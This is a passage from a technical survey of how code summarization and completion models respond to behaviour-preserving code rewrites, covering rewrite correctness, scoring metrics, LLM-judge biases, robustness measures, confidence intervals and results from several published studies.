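| Swap a comparison | `a < b` | `b > a` | Computing `a` or `b` has side effects |
| Swap an addition | `a + b` | `b + a` | Text and lists |

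The conversion from `while` to `for` is the only one in the table that always preserves the program's behavior in C, C++ and Java, because the empty parts of the `for` loop do nothing.

The `+=` rewrite is safe for the counter in `count_long` because the counter is a number. For a Python list, `x += [4]` adds an element to the existing list, whereas `x = x + [4]` creates a new one. If a function receives the list as an argument, only `x += [4]` changes the caller's list. He and colleagues apply the rewrite to every `+=` in their Python code anyway. They describe it as a heuristic and expect few failures because their programs mostly do arithmetic on plain numbers, but they did not count the failures. The rewrite can also fail in Java. If `x` is a `byte`, a small integer type, `x += 1` compiles but `x = x + 1` does not.

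Swapping the operands of an addition requires knowing their types, since `"ab" + "c"` and `"c" + "ab"` produce different strings. Python programs usually do not state types, so Mahmud and colleagues use a program to infer them and skip the addition if the result is uncertain. Saghatchian and colleagues swap the two sides of a comparison only when both are plain variables, because in cases such as `f() < g()`, swapping makes the functions run in the opposite order.

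Negated comparisons are easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues list `!(y>=x)` as a replacement for `x < y`, but if `x` is 1 and `y` is 2, the original is true and the replacement is false. The mistake may be only in the printed example. The correct form for whole numbers is `!(x>=y)`. With decimal numbers, this form fails if either value is NaN, the special value for an undefined result such as 0/0. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so `x < y` is false and `!(x>=y)` is true.

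Some rewrites on the same list change the program's output. One deletes `print` statements, and another replaces Python's `True` with `1`, which prints differently. These edits may not affect a summary, but they do not meet Mahmud and colleagues' definition, and a test that checks the output would detect them.

Mahmud and colleagues use 14 kinds of change, of which nine edit existing code and five add code that has no effect. Six of the nine are the iterator rewrite, the `if`/`else` swap, the split condition, the swapped comparison, the swapped operands, and the renaming of local variables. Developers would rarely make the other three by hand: putting `not not` in front of a condition, splitting a string such as `"error"` into `"err" + "or"`, and copying the body of a `while` loop so that the first pass runs separately.

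### Why inserted code needs separate results

Dead code is code that never runs, such as a block under `if False:`, or whose result the program never uses. Inserting it leaves the original statements unchanged but makes the program longer and can introduce new words. A model that does worse afterwards may be sensitive to the extra text, which is a different weakness from failing to recognize a rewritten loop.

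The inserted text can also be misleading. Mahmud and colleagues take method names and pieces of text from a bug's description and put them in useless methods and assignments, so a search of the project for those words also finds the useless code. They also add an `if False:` block with a dummy assignment, and wrap existing code in a condition that is always true or in error handling that re-raises every error.

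Wang and colleagues put dead code in their "syntax" category, together with loop conversion, swapped operands and three kinds of variable renaming. Their main figure for the category counts a problem as solved only if the model succeeds after every one of these edits. Readers interested in loops therefore need the separate figures for each edit to see which one caused a failure. Li and colleagues put insertions and deletions in a separate group.

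Code that never runs can still change what a program does. For example, adding `if False: total = 0` to a function that reads a global variable called `total` makes the function crash, because Python then treats `total` as a local variable. Adding a method can also affect a class that inspects its own contents, as Python's `Enum` classes do. Mahmud and colleagues skip such classes. They also insert code after a function's docstring, because Python recognizes a docstring only if it comes first.

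### Checking that the behaviour is the same

Published rules are often wrong. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) reports a manual check of 39 transformations from earlier publications, all with available implementations and all meant to preserve the behaviour of C or C++ code. Of these, 23 changed what the code did. The check found no errors in the other 16, but some of them may have rarer faults.

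The first automatic check is to compile the rewritten code, or at least parse it if the language has no separate compilation step. This finds the duplicate declaration of `i` and the Java `byte` problem, but not a loop that runs forever or a reversed comparison.

The next step is to run the same tests on the original and the rewritten program and compare the results test by test. A test that failed before should still fail. The run needs a time limit, because a skipped increment can produce a program that never finishes. Saghatchian and colleagues allow 30 seconds. They also require each rewrite to change the syntax tree, which removes cases where a rule had nothing to change. Keeping those identical pairs would make a model look more stable than it is.

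Rewriting tools usually parse the code, edit the syntax tree and print it as text again, and the printing can change the spacing or remove comments. Saghatchian and colleagues therefore parse and print the original code too, so that the two versions differ only in the intended rewrite.

Each rule also needs a separate run in which the tool applies only that rule, at every possible place, so that any changed test result can be traced to it. Mahmud and colleagues did this for all 14 of their rules on three large Python projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics, 12,994 tests), sqlfluff (checking database queries, 10,060 tests) and xarray (labeled data tables, 19,917 tests). None of the roughly 43,000 test results changed.

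This is strong evidence that the rules preserve behaviour on ordinary code, but the main experiment combined three changes in each version of a project. If every rule preserves behaviour on all code, any sequence of them does too. But the separate runs tested each rule only on the original code, and one rewrite can create new places to apply another. Mahmud and colleagues therefore also ran each task's tests on every combined version, and used only the versions that gave the expected results.

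Tests can miss a fault even when they execute the faulty line. In the loop from `remove_Occ` without its `break`, searching "cat" for "t" gives "ca" in both versions, because the match is at the last position and the loop ends there anyway. Searching for "z" changes nothing in either version. Tests with only these two searches would pass, and the error would appear only with a character nearer the start. Saghatchian and colleagues added an extra test to eight of their programs because the existing tests had no unusual cases. They point out that a failed test proves two programs differ, but passing every test does not prove they are the same. For a short function, an experimenter can check more thoroughly by running both versions on thousands of random inputs.

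Wang and colleagues also showed five experienced Python programmers 150 pairs of original and edited problems and asked whether the meaning was exactly the same (1), slightly different (0.5) or completely different (0). The average was 0.92, and for 90 percent of the pairs at least three of the five chose "exactly the same". In a separate task, the programmers rated on a similar scale how natural the problems looked. The originals averaged 0.92 on both of the study's datasets, and the edited versions averaged 0.75 on one and 0.80 on the other, mainly because the edits included deliberate typing errors.

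These ratings cover every kind of edit in the study, including reworded descriptions and misspelled function names, so they do not show how many of the loop rewrites were correct. For code that runs, tests are better evidence of correctness than a reader's impression, since a person could easily approve the `while` version of `remove_Occ` without noticing what the `break` does. Ratings are more useful for judging whether a programmer might plausibly write the new version, which tests cannot measure, but the programmers often disagreed about this. Their agreement was 0.36 for naturalness and 0.52 for meaning, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

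## Measuring how much the output changed

Unit tests can show whether a completed function works, whatever names it uses. Summaries have no equivalent test, so researchers compare them with reference summaries or have a person or another language model rate them. Comparing with references causes problems in renaming experiments because reference summaries share many words with the original identifiers.

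### Scores based on shared words

The reference summary for `average_delay`, the example function in the second section, was "Return the average delay of an airline's flights." The table gives the scores of three invented summaries against it, with "airline" and "airline's" counted as the same word.

| Case | Summary | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | "Return the average delay of flights for an airline." | Yes | 0.53 | 0.82 |
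| Placeholder names | "Compute the mean delay of items with a given airline." | Yes | 0 | 0.44 |
| Mistaken | "Return the total delay of an airline's flights." | No | 0.59 | 0.88 |

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of *n*-word runs in the generated summary that also occur in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, is below 1 if the generated summary is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. The placeholder summary shares four of its ten words with the reference and one of its nine word pairs ("delay of"). It shares no run of three words, so p₃ is 0 and so is the whole score. Most software avoids this by smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values. Because there are several ways to smooth, *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compares BLEU variants with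 human ratings. BLEU scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same variant.

ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, with or without other words in between. *P* is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the generated summary, and *R* is its length divided by the length of the reference:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

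The constant β sets the weight of *R* relative to *P*, and the table uses β = 1. For the placeholder summary, the shared sequence is "the delay of airline", so *P* is 4/10, *R* is 4/8 and the score is 0.44.

METEOR matches single words and also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, so it could match "mean" with "average". *Abstract Syntax Tree for Programming Language Understanding and Representation* (2023) gives the formula as:

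METEOR = (1 − γ × frag^β) × P × R / (α × P + (1 − α) × R)

*P* and *R* are now the shares of matched words in the generated summary and the reference, respectively. frag rises when the matched words are scattered rather than contiguous, and α, β and γ are constants that the software sets.

In the table, renaming cuts the ROUGE-L score almost in half, although both summaries are correct, because the words "average" and "flights" disappeared from the summary along with the old names. Part of the drop is justified, since "items" is less informative than "flights". But the incorrect summary, which confuses a total with an average, scores highest on both measures because it contains almost every word of the reference.

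The size of the drop also depends on the metric. When Li and colleagues renamed identifiers in Java, one small Transformer's BLEU score fell by 8 percent, ROUGE-L by 11 percent and METEOR by 33 percent. These percentages are relative to the original scores. BLEU, for example, fell from 13.80 to 12.69, a drop of 1.11 points. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing whether each one reports points or percentages.

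### Embedding similarity

An embedding, the list of numbers that represented a name in the second section, can also represent a whole summary. *A Prompt Learning Framework for Source Code Summarization* (2023) uses Sentence-BERT, a model that produces such embeddings, and compares the two lists *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The formula multiplies the lists number by number, adds the results, and divides by the lists' lengths. Two summaries can score close to 1 without sharing a word. However, "total delay" and "average delay" are also close in meaning, so this score may miss the mistake in the table too.

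Embedding similarity agrees better with human judgment than most word-overlap scores do. In *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), experts rated several hundred generated summaries, and Sentence-BERT's correlation with their ratings was about 14 percent higher than BLEU's. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) tested more scores against two sets of human ratings. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that a score ranks the summaries exactly as people did, and 0 means no relation.

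| Score | Correlation with rated overall quality | Correlation with rated similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| voyage-code-3 (a newer embedding model) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Claude as judge, with the reference | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude as judge, without the reference | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Even the best score matches human ratings of overall quality only moderately well, and the difference between Claude and voyage-code-3 in that column was not statistically significant. The overall ratings cover only Java.

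An experimenter can also leave out the reference summary and measure the similarity between a model's summaries of the original and the rewritten code. This directly measures how much the output changed, but not whether it became better or worse.

### Another language model as judge

A judge model rates a summary after reading it with the code and sometimes the reference. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) replaced function and variable names with random ones, then used a judge with a scale from 0 to 4 because they considered ROUGE invalid after such a change.

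The choice of metric can reverse a result even without renaming. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B extra information about the code's structure, its METEOR score fell from 18.31 to 15.73, but the judge's average rating rose from 2.78 to 3.23. Only human ratings of the same summaries could show which metric was right.

Renaming can itself bias the models used as judges. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs correctly solved a given task, then replaced every variable name with 24 random letters and asked again. The accuracy of the judgments shifted by 4.3 percentage points on average. In 80 percent of the comparisons, the shift was towards calling programs correct, whether or not they were. After the renaming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate on Python programs rose by 8.8 points for correct programs and 11.7 points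 for incorrect ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made the judge stricter, while random names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before deciding reduced the shift on incorrect programs from 11.7 to 7.4 points, but its accuracy on unchanged programs also fell. These judges rated code, so the results may not hold for ratings of summaries. Still, a judge that sees the renamed code might change its rating because of the names, even if the summary is equally good. It is safer to show the judge the original code both times, without revealing which version the summary came from.

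A judge may also favor its own output. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7 percent of the summaries it had written itself. Those summaries may have been good, but ratings this close to the maximum do little to distinguish between them. GPT showed no such preference and rated the systems built on GPT-4 worst. Robinson and Kummerfeld recommend using a judge together with an embedding score and having people do the final evaluation. They also tried to make the judge rate one quality at a time, such as conciseness, but the ratings still mostly reflected whether the summary contained the important information.

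Irrelevant remarks in the prompt can also change a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose the better of two pieces of code and added a short note about each. When a note described one answer as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia", a GPT-based judge's accuracy at picking the better unit tests fell from 77.46 to 62.51 percent. Judges may also prefer whichever answer comes first, so Zhao and colleagues recommend presenting each pair in both orders. Leaving out cases where a judge doesn't answer in the required format could bias the comparison too. One small general-purpose Qwen model used that format only about 44 percent of the time.

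### Scores for completions

For next-token completion, Li and colleagues use mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks the possible next tokens by probability, and the score depends on the position of the correct one:

MRR = (1/N) × (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N)

If the correct tokens in three tests rank first, second and fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or 0.58.

For function completion, the usual score is the pass rate, the share of programs that pass all their unit tests. When a model writes several answers for each problem, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is correct. If *c* of *n* answers pass the tests, the value for that problem is:

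pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 4 of 10 answers pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or about 0.67. The reported score is the average over all problems.

If the tests or the scoring program expect the old names, the experimenter can change the names in the model's code back before scoring. This is fair for code, where a name only has to refer to the right thing. In a summary, though, changing "the items in `para0`" to "the items in `flights`" would credit the model with a word it could not have gotten from the renamed code.

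### Losses, gains and worst cases

An average score can hide most of the changes in a model's results. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems when given the original code. With one rewritten version of the code for each problem, it fails 12 of those 60 but solves 7 of the 40 it failed before. The pass rate falls by only 5 points, from 60% to 55%, but 19 results changed. Each of these changes, from right to wrong or wrong to right, is a flip.

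Wang and colleagues designed the three measures in *ReCode* for several rewritten versions of each problem. If *s* is the number of versions and the model writes one answer for each, the measures are:

- **Robust Pass** = problems the model solves on all *s* versions / all problems
- **Robust Drop** = (original pass rate − Robust Pass) / original pass rate
- **Robust Relative** = (losses + gains) / all problems

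Here a loss is a problem that the model solves in its original form but fails on at least one version. A gain is a problem that the model fails in its original form but solves on at least one version. Robust Pass is a worst-case score because a single failure excludes a problem.

Suppose the experimenter now makes five versions of each of the 100 problems. The model solves 42 problems in every version, and it also solved all 42 originally. Of the 40 problems it originally failed, it solves 9 in at least one version.

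| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original pass rate | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Pass rate on one version | (60 − 12 + 7) / 100 | 55% |
| Flips on one version | (12 + 7) / 100 | 19% |
| Robust Pass | 42 / 100 | 42% |
| Robust Drop | (60 − 42) / 60 | 30% |
| Robust Relative | (18 + 9) / 100 | 27% |

Gained problems can lower Robust Drop even when the model loses just as many problems. If the model had solved 3 of the 9 gained problems on all five versions, Robust Pass would be 45 percent and Robust Drop 25 percent, although it would still have lost the same 18 problems. Robust Relative would remain 27 percent.

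A low Robust Relative isn't necessarily good either, since a model that solves nothing scores 0. Wang and colleagues found that the largest Python-trained version of CodeGen, a 2022 code model, had a higher Robust Pass than the smallest (0.217 against 0.174), but also a higher Robust Relative (36 against 28 percent). They recommend reporting all three measures.

When a model gives several answers per version, Wang and colleagues group the first answers to all versions into one set, the second answers into another, and so on. A set is correct only if every answer in it is correct. The number of correct sets replaces *c* in the formula for pass@k. As *k* grew, Robust Drop stayed about the same but Robust Relative rose, so studies with different values of *k* are hard to compare. Both measures rose with the number of versions and then began to level off. Wang and colleagues chose five versions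 as a compromise between computation and thoroughness.

### Higher accuracy with many lost answers

Aditi (2026) found this pattern in an experiment reported in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. SystemVerilog is a language for describing hardware, and an assertion is a statement about how a circuit must behave, written so that software can check it. Generating assertions resembles summarization because the model has to describe what existing code does. Unlike an English summary, an assertion has a precise logical meaning, so a program can check whether it matches the reference.

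Aditi tested two models on 40 programs that required 295 assertions. One rewrite replaced the identifiers with neutral names such as `id_000`, and the scoring program translated them back before checking the answers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite produced 159 correct assertions (53.9 percent) from the original code and 188 (63.7 percent) from the renamed code. This net gain of 29 combines 60 assertions that became correct and 31 that became incorrect.

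Aditi divides the losses by the number of originally correct answers and calls the result invariance failure, which was 31/159, or 19.5 percent. The share of answers that flipped in either direction was (31 + 60)/295, or 30.8 percent. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy changed by only 1 point, with 21 losses and 18 gains. Judged by accuracy alone, renaming would seem to help one model and hardly affect the other.

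Aditi also read 30 of the lost answers across all the rewrites and found no scoring errors. Two had combined several assertions into one against the instructions, and the other 28 were real failures. Adding unnecessary brackets to the code made DeepSeek lose 27.0 percent of its correct answers, more than renaming did, so some of the losses after renaming may come from a general sensitivity to any change in the text.

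### Which programs to count and how much of each to change

Including programs that a rewrite cannot change makes its measured effect smaller. Suppose only 25 of 100 programs contain a loop that the rewrite can change, and the model solves 5 fewer of them after the rewrite. The pass rate falls by 20 points on those 25 programs, but by only 5 points across all 100. Li and colleagues test each rewrite only on the code that it can change.

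When a rewrite applies to only some programs, the original score has to come from those same programs, because they may be easier or harder than the rest. In Li and colleagues' Java token completion tests, one model scored 0.72 on the original programs used for loop and other block rewrites, but 0.59 on those used for insertions and deletions. Aditi's rewrite that reorders conditions applied to 38 of the 40 programs, so its original score also differs slightly.

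The share of changed tokens matters too. `count_long` from the first section has 29 compiler tokens, not counting spaces and line breaks. Renaming all its variables changes 9 of them, or 31 percent. Renaming only the most frequent variable, `total`, changes 3, or 10 percent. The `while` version replaces 5 tokens with 20, which makes the function about 50 percent longer. Reporting the changed share and the added length separately shows these differences.

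In large software projects, the share of code changed is usually much smaller. The rewrites that Mahmud and colleagues applied targeted a median of 6.9 percent of source lines in one set of tasks and 7.7 percent in another, not counting inserted lines. A small effect there is not evidence that completely renaming a short function would also have a small effect. Dividing the effect by the share of changed tokens doesn't fix this, because the two may not grow in proportion. Mahmud and colleagues propose rewriting 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the eligible places, but have not run the experiment.

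Results can be reported as an average over versions or as a worst-case score. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of solving each version of a problem, independently of the other versions. Its average score is 90 percent, but its chance of solving all five versions of a problem is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The average estimates how often a programmer with an ordinary coding style will get a correct answer, while the worst-case score estimates how often the answer will be correct whichever version the programmer writes. The averages reported by Mahmud and colleagues are therefore not comparable with a Robust Pass score.

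### Random variation and confidence intervals

Many models choose their tokens partly at random, so the answer can change even when the code does not. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.9, two attempts at the same 100 problems will differ on about 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 18 of them. The 19 flips in the invented case could then be almost entirely random. An experimenter can check this by running the original code twice and counting the flips between the two runs. Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to judges. Their consistency rate is the share of cases in which two identical requests lead to the same verdict.

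Always choosing the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, removes most of this variation. Wang and colleagues used it, as did Aditi. Output from models that run on a company's servers may still vary slightly, so Moon and colleagues averaged three runs of each such model even with the randomness setting at zero.

Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents, which take many steps and vary more between runs. They ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Twenty runs estimate the average effect more precisely when each uses a different version than when they repeat a few versions.

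A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured change is. Because the model attempts the same problems before and after the rewrite, the calculation should use the paired results. With *L* losses and *G* gains among *N* problems, the change in the pass rate and its standard error are approximately:

change = (G − L) / N

standard error = √(L + G − (G − L)² / N) / N

In the invented case, *L* is 12, *G* is 7 and *N* is 100. The change is −5 points, with a standard error of 4.3 points. A 95 percent interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from −13.5 to +3.5 points, so the rewrite may have no average effect. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a wider interval, from −18.7 to +8.7 points. With the same proportions of losses and gains, the experiment would need about 290 problems for the interval to exclude zero.

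Scores such as ROUGE-L vary by degree, so they need a different method from right-or-wrong results. A common one is the bootstrap. The experimenter calculates the change in score for each function, draws a new sample of functions from the original set, with repeats allowed, and averages their changes. After repeating the sampling and averaging thousands of times, the experimenter takes the middle 95 percent of the averages as the confidence interval.

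Aditi's 295 assertions came from only 40 programs and can't be treated as independent, because a model that misreads one program may get several assertions wrong. Aditi therefore resampled whole programs. For DeepSeek's 9.8-point gain after renaming, the interval ran from −2.5 to +21.6 points, so the improvement could be chance. The interval for its invariance failure rate was 8.8 to 30.6 percent. The experiment thus gives better evidence that some correct answers disappear after renaming than that overall accuracy rises.

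Mahmud and colleagues kept their 54 tasks fixed and resampled only the runs, so their intervals show how much the result would vary if they repeated the experiment on the same tasks, not how it would change with other tasks. The choice of tasks matters because a few can produce most of an effect. In the configuration with the largest drop, 6.7 points on average, three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. The results for single tasks are much less certain. With 20 runs on each side, a difference had to be about 25 points for its interval to exclude zero. This happened in 14 of 432 comparisons, no more than chance alone could produce.

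## How code summarizers respond

### Early tests on method names

*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test on a Java method from Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. The method compares two records of attempts to run an application, first by application number and then, if those are equal, by subtracting one attempt number from the other. code2vec, a 2019 neural network that predicts a method's name from its body, correctly proposed `compareTo`. Renaming the parameter `other` to `var0` changed the prediction to `getCount`, even though the body still called another method named `compareTo` and `var0` was in the vocabulary of the training data.

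code2vec works from the syntax tree. It collects paths that each connect two leaves of the tree, such as a use of `other` and the name `getAttemptId`, and combines them into one list of numbers, from which it chooses a name. Renaming a variable leaves the paths as they are but changes the word at the end of every path that touches the variable. Rabin and colleagues compared code2vec with two other models. code2seq reads each path step by step and builds the name one word at a time. GGNN, a gated graph neural network, adds links to the tree that show, for example, which later statements depend on a value.

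They trained each model on three collections of Java code, with about 700,000, 4 million and 16 million methods. Then they applied six kinds of rewrite to the test methods, changing one place at a time, so a method with three variables produced three renamed versions. The table shows the percentage of rewritten methods whose predicted name changed, averaged over the three collections.

| Rewrite | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
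|---|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 44.9 | 48.5 | 33.4 |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 52.3 | 44.0 | 33.2 |
| Replace `switch` with `if` | 38.4 | 32.8 | 44.8 |
| Invert a true/false variable | 49.2 | 49.0 | 32.5 |
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| Insert an unused statement | 33.8 | 39.2 | 38.5 |

Replacing one type of loop with another changed the prediction about as often as renaming a variable, although it alters the syntax tree much more. Of the rewrites, swapping two statements disrupted code2vec the most, even though it keeps every name and statement.

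These percentages exaggerate the practical damage, because the models were usually wrong before the rewrite. Methods with an incorrect original prediction outnumbered those with a correct one by 2.8 to 1. On the largest collection, renaming changed 42 percent of code2vec's predictions, but about nine in ten of those changes replaced one wrong name with another. The share of correct predictions that became wrong is more informative. For the largest collection, the researchers' counts give these values:

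| Correct predictions lost | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 17% | 24% | 5% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` | 13% | 12% | 2% |

By this measure, renaming hurt all three models more than the loop exchange did. The rewrites also made correct predictions wrong much more often than they corrected wrong ones. Across all rewrites, 23 percent of code2vec's correct predictions became wrong, while fewer than 3 percent of its wrong ones became correct.

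Renaming more variables changed more predictions, except with GGNN. Among methods in the largest collection that had at least four variables, renaming a quarter of the variables changed 46 percent of code2vec's predictions, renaming half changed 53 percent, and renaming three quarters changed 57 percent. For GGNN, the share of changed predictions stayed between 33 and 36 percent. With code2vec and code2seq, predictions also changed more often for long methods than for short ones.

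Rabin and colleagues also report F1, a score based on how many words the predicted and real names share, and conclude that it fell after the rewrites. Their figures can't support this for single rewrites, because the researchers compared the rewritten methods with the whole original test set. On the largest collection, code2vec scored 37.65 on all the original methods and 62.60 on those in which a `switch` had become an `if`. This is probably because methods with a `switch` were easier to name even before the rewrite, not because the rewrite helped the model.

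An earlier version of the study, Rabin and Alipour's *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020), included a seventh rewrite that wrapped statements in error handling. It changed 47 percent of code2vec's predictions on the smallest collection. But the wrapper catches errors that the original method would have passed on, so the two versions behave differently when an error occurs, as the researchers point out. The later study leaves this rewrite out.

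### Full summaries from small Transformers

Rewriting code can make a summary slightly worse, whereas a predicted method name either changes or stays the same. Li and colleagues measured the effect on summaries using small Transformers trained from scratch on about 165,000 Java functions and 252,000 Python functions, with their descriptions, from CodeSearchNet. The models had six layers and, unlike most current models, did not split identifiers into smaller pieces. The researchers wrote 27 rewrites for Java and 24 for Python, ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

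For the model that read the code as a plain sequence of tokens, the table shows how much each group of rewrites changed the scores in Java, as a percentage of the original score.

| Group of rewrites | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers (functions, classes and variables) | −8.0 | −11.0 | −33.1 |
| Insertions and deletions | −5.3 | −7.9 | −10.8 |
| Blocks (loops and `if` statements) | +0.8 | +0.5 | +3.7 |
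| Single statements, such as `x += 1` to `x = x + 1` | −0.4 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Single tokens, such as `int` to `long` | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.2 |

METEOR fell by the largest percentage after renaming because it started at only 7.53. It fell by 2.49 points, slightly less than ROUGE-L, which fell by 2.67. In Python, renaming lowered the scores less, by 4.8, 7.1 and 17.7 percent, with the three metrics in the same order.

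Block rewrites barely changed the scores. In Python, BLEU fell by 0.9 percent. In Java, METEOR rose, but this is probably noise, since swapping the two branches of an `if` statement gives a model no new information about the code. If so, differences of a few percent in METEOR mean little in this experiment.

Rewriting loops may affect summaries even though the average effect for blocks is small, because the block group mixes several rewrites. In Java it contains the change from `for` to `while`, the reverse change, two ways of rewriting a chain of conditions, the swap of `if` and `else`, and the split condition. Python has no equivalent of the `while`-to-`for` rewrite, but its group includes moving a calculation into a new function. Li and colleagues report only the group's average for summarization, so rewrites with no effect could dilute a real effect of loops, and opposite effects could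 cancel out. In their example from the first section, the `while` version of one method got a clearly different summary.

The size of the drop also depended on the model's design. When Li and colleagues had a Transformer represent token order by the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, renaming in Java lowered BLEU by 6.1 percent rather than 8.0, and METEOR by 22.6 percent rather than 33.1.

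In Python, the model that was also given the syntax tree was more stable under renaming, mainly because it was worse on the original code. Its BLEU fell by only 1.2 percent, from 12.93 to 12.78. BLEU for the model without the tree fell from 13.84 to 13.17, but that model still scored higher after renaming.

In another of their experiments, inserting unrelated code into the middle of Java functions lowered a small summarizer's BLEU score by 12 percent, from 13.80 to 12.13, more than renaming did. In Python, inserting unrelated code lowered the score by 16 percent at the front of a function and by 10 percent at the end.

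### Pre-trained models

Later summarizers learned from large amounts of code and text, and were then trained further, or fine-tuned, on pairs of functions and descriptions. Sontakke, Patwardhan and colleagues (2022), in *Code Summarization*, concluded that such models rely heavily on comments, function names and variable names. They found that masking these made the summaries worse, while small edits that drastically changed what a program did hardly changed the summaries.

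In *Understanding Code Semantics*, Mondal, Lodha and colleagues (2023) describe that experiment as a test of PLBART, a pre-trained model from 2021, and similar models. They extended it to CodeBERT and two sizes of CodeT5. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary code or used versions already fine-tuned by others, and replaced the function and variable names in the test code with placeholders such as `func1` and `arg1`. The table gives BLEU scores before and after this renaming.

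| Model | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (173 million parameters) | 19.06 → 13.03 | 14.90 → 7.34 | 17.65 → 13.42 |
| CodeT5-small (60 million) | 19.96 → 12.92 | 15.32 → 9.51 | 20.02 → 15.06 |
| CodeT5-base (223 million) | 20.01 → 12.81 | 16.16 → 9.04 | 20.31 → 14.05 |

Renaming identifiers lowered the pre-trained models' BLEU scores by 32 to 36 percent in Python and by 24 to 31 percent in Java, several times as much as it lowered those of the small Transformers. The pre-trained models started with higher scores, but after renaming they scored about as low as the small ones. This comparison is only rough because the two studies may have calculated BLEU differently, but it suggests that much of what the models gained from pre-training depended on names.

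The figures are less exact than they look, for three reasons. The scores for the original code come from the papers that introduced the models, although Mondal and colleagues say their own versions scored almost the same. In JavaScript, their tool could rename only 2,157 of the 3,291 test functions, so the two scores in each cell cover different sets of code. The tool also did not always rename consistently. In one Python example, it changed `loop` to `var1` where the function defines it but not in the lines that use it. The renamed function would crash, and the remaining old names could help the model.

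Some summaries were obviously useless. For a JavaScript function that registers a loader for a language, CodeT5-base wrote "set variable0 to variable1 with variable2", which only repeats the placeholders. For a function that sends an event to its subscribers, it wrote "This function is the function that is called when the function is called." The function body still contained the words `subscribers` and `preprocessorsPublishData`. The same model, fine-tuned on both original and renamed code, wrote "Publishes data to all subscribers." The renamed function therefore still contained evidence of its purpose that the ordinary model had failed to use.

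When Mondal and colleagues added unreachable code after the `return` statement of Python functions, the BLEU score of CodeT5-base hardly changed, from 20.01 to 19.83. Adding commented-out code at the start of the function lowered the score to 16.26, and renaming identifiers lowered it to 12.81.

Most of the loss after renaming may come from the function name alone. Haldar and Hockenmaier scrambled only the function names in the same collection of Python functions, and the BLEU score of a CodeT5 model about the size of CodeT5-base fell 34 percent, from 17.66 to 11.59. In the experiment that also replaced variable names, CodeT5-base's score fell 36 percent. The two studies used different versions of BLEU and different replacement names, so the similarity could be partly a coincidence. It is consistent, though, with the overlap between function names and reference summaries described in the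 second section.

### Large language models

Haldar and Hockenmaier gave the same functions to three larger models from 2023 without fine-tuning them. Each prompt contained ten example functions with their descriptions. The table gives the BLEU scores when functions had their original name, a scrambled name, or the name of a different function.

| Model | Original name | Scrambled name | Another function's name |
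|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 17.66 | 11.59 | 11.34 |
| PaLM 2 | 19.23 | 18.72 | 15.69 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 22.36 | 20.09 | 19.53 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 22.41 | 21.25 | 21.23 |

The larger models lost 3 to 10 percent with scrambled names, but they may be able to undo the scrambling, so the last column is a better test. There, PaLM 2 lost 18 percent and the largest Llama 2 model only 5 percent. Even so, Haldar and Hockenmaier found cases in which both models described the original function acceptably but described the altered version according to its false name.

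They also scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts through their embeddings. Two unrelated descriptions from this experiment still had a median score of 75.0, compared with 84.3 for a summary and its correct description. When functions were given another function's name, CodeT5's score fell from 83.95 to 78.53, a drop of more than half the distance between those medians. The largest Llama 2 model's score fell from 86.95 to 84.30.

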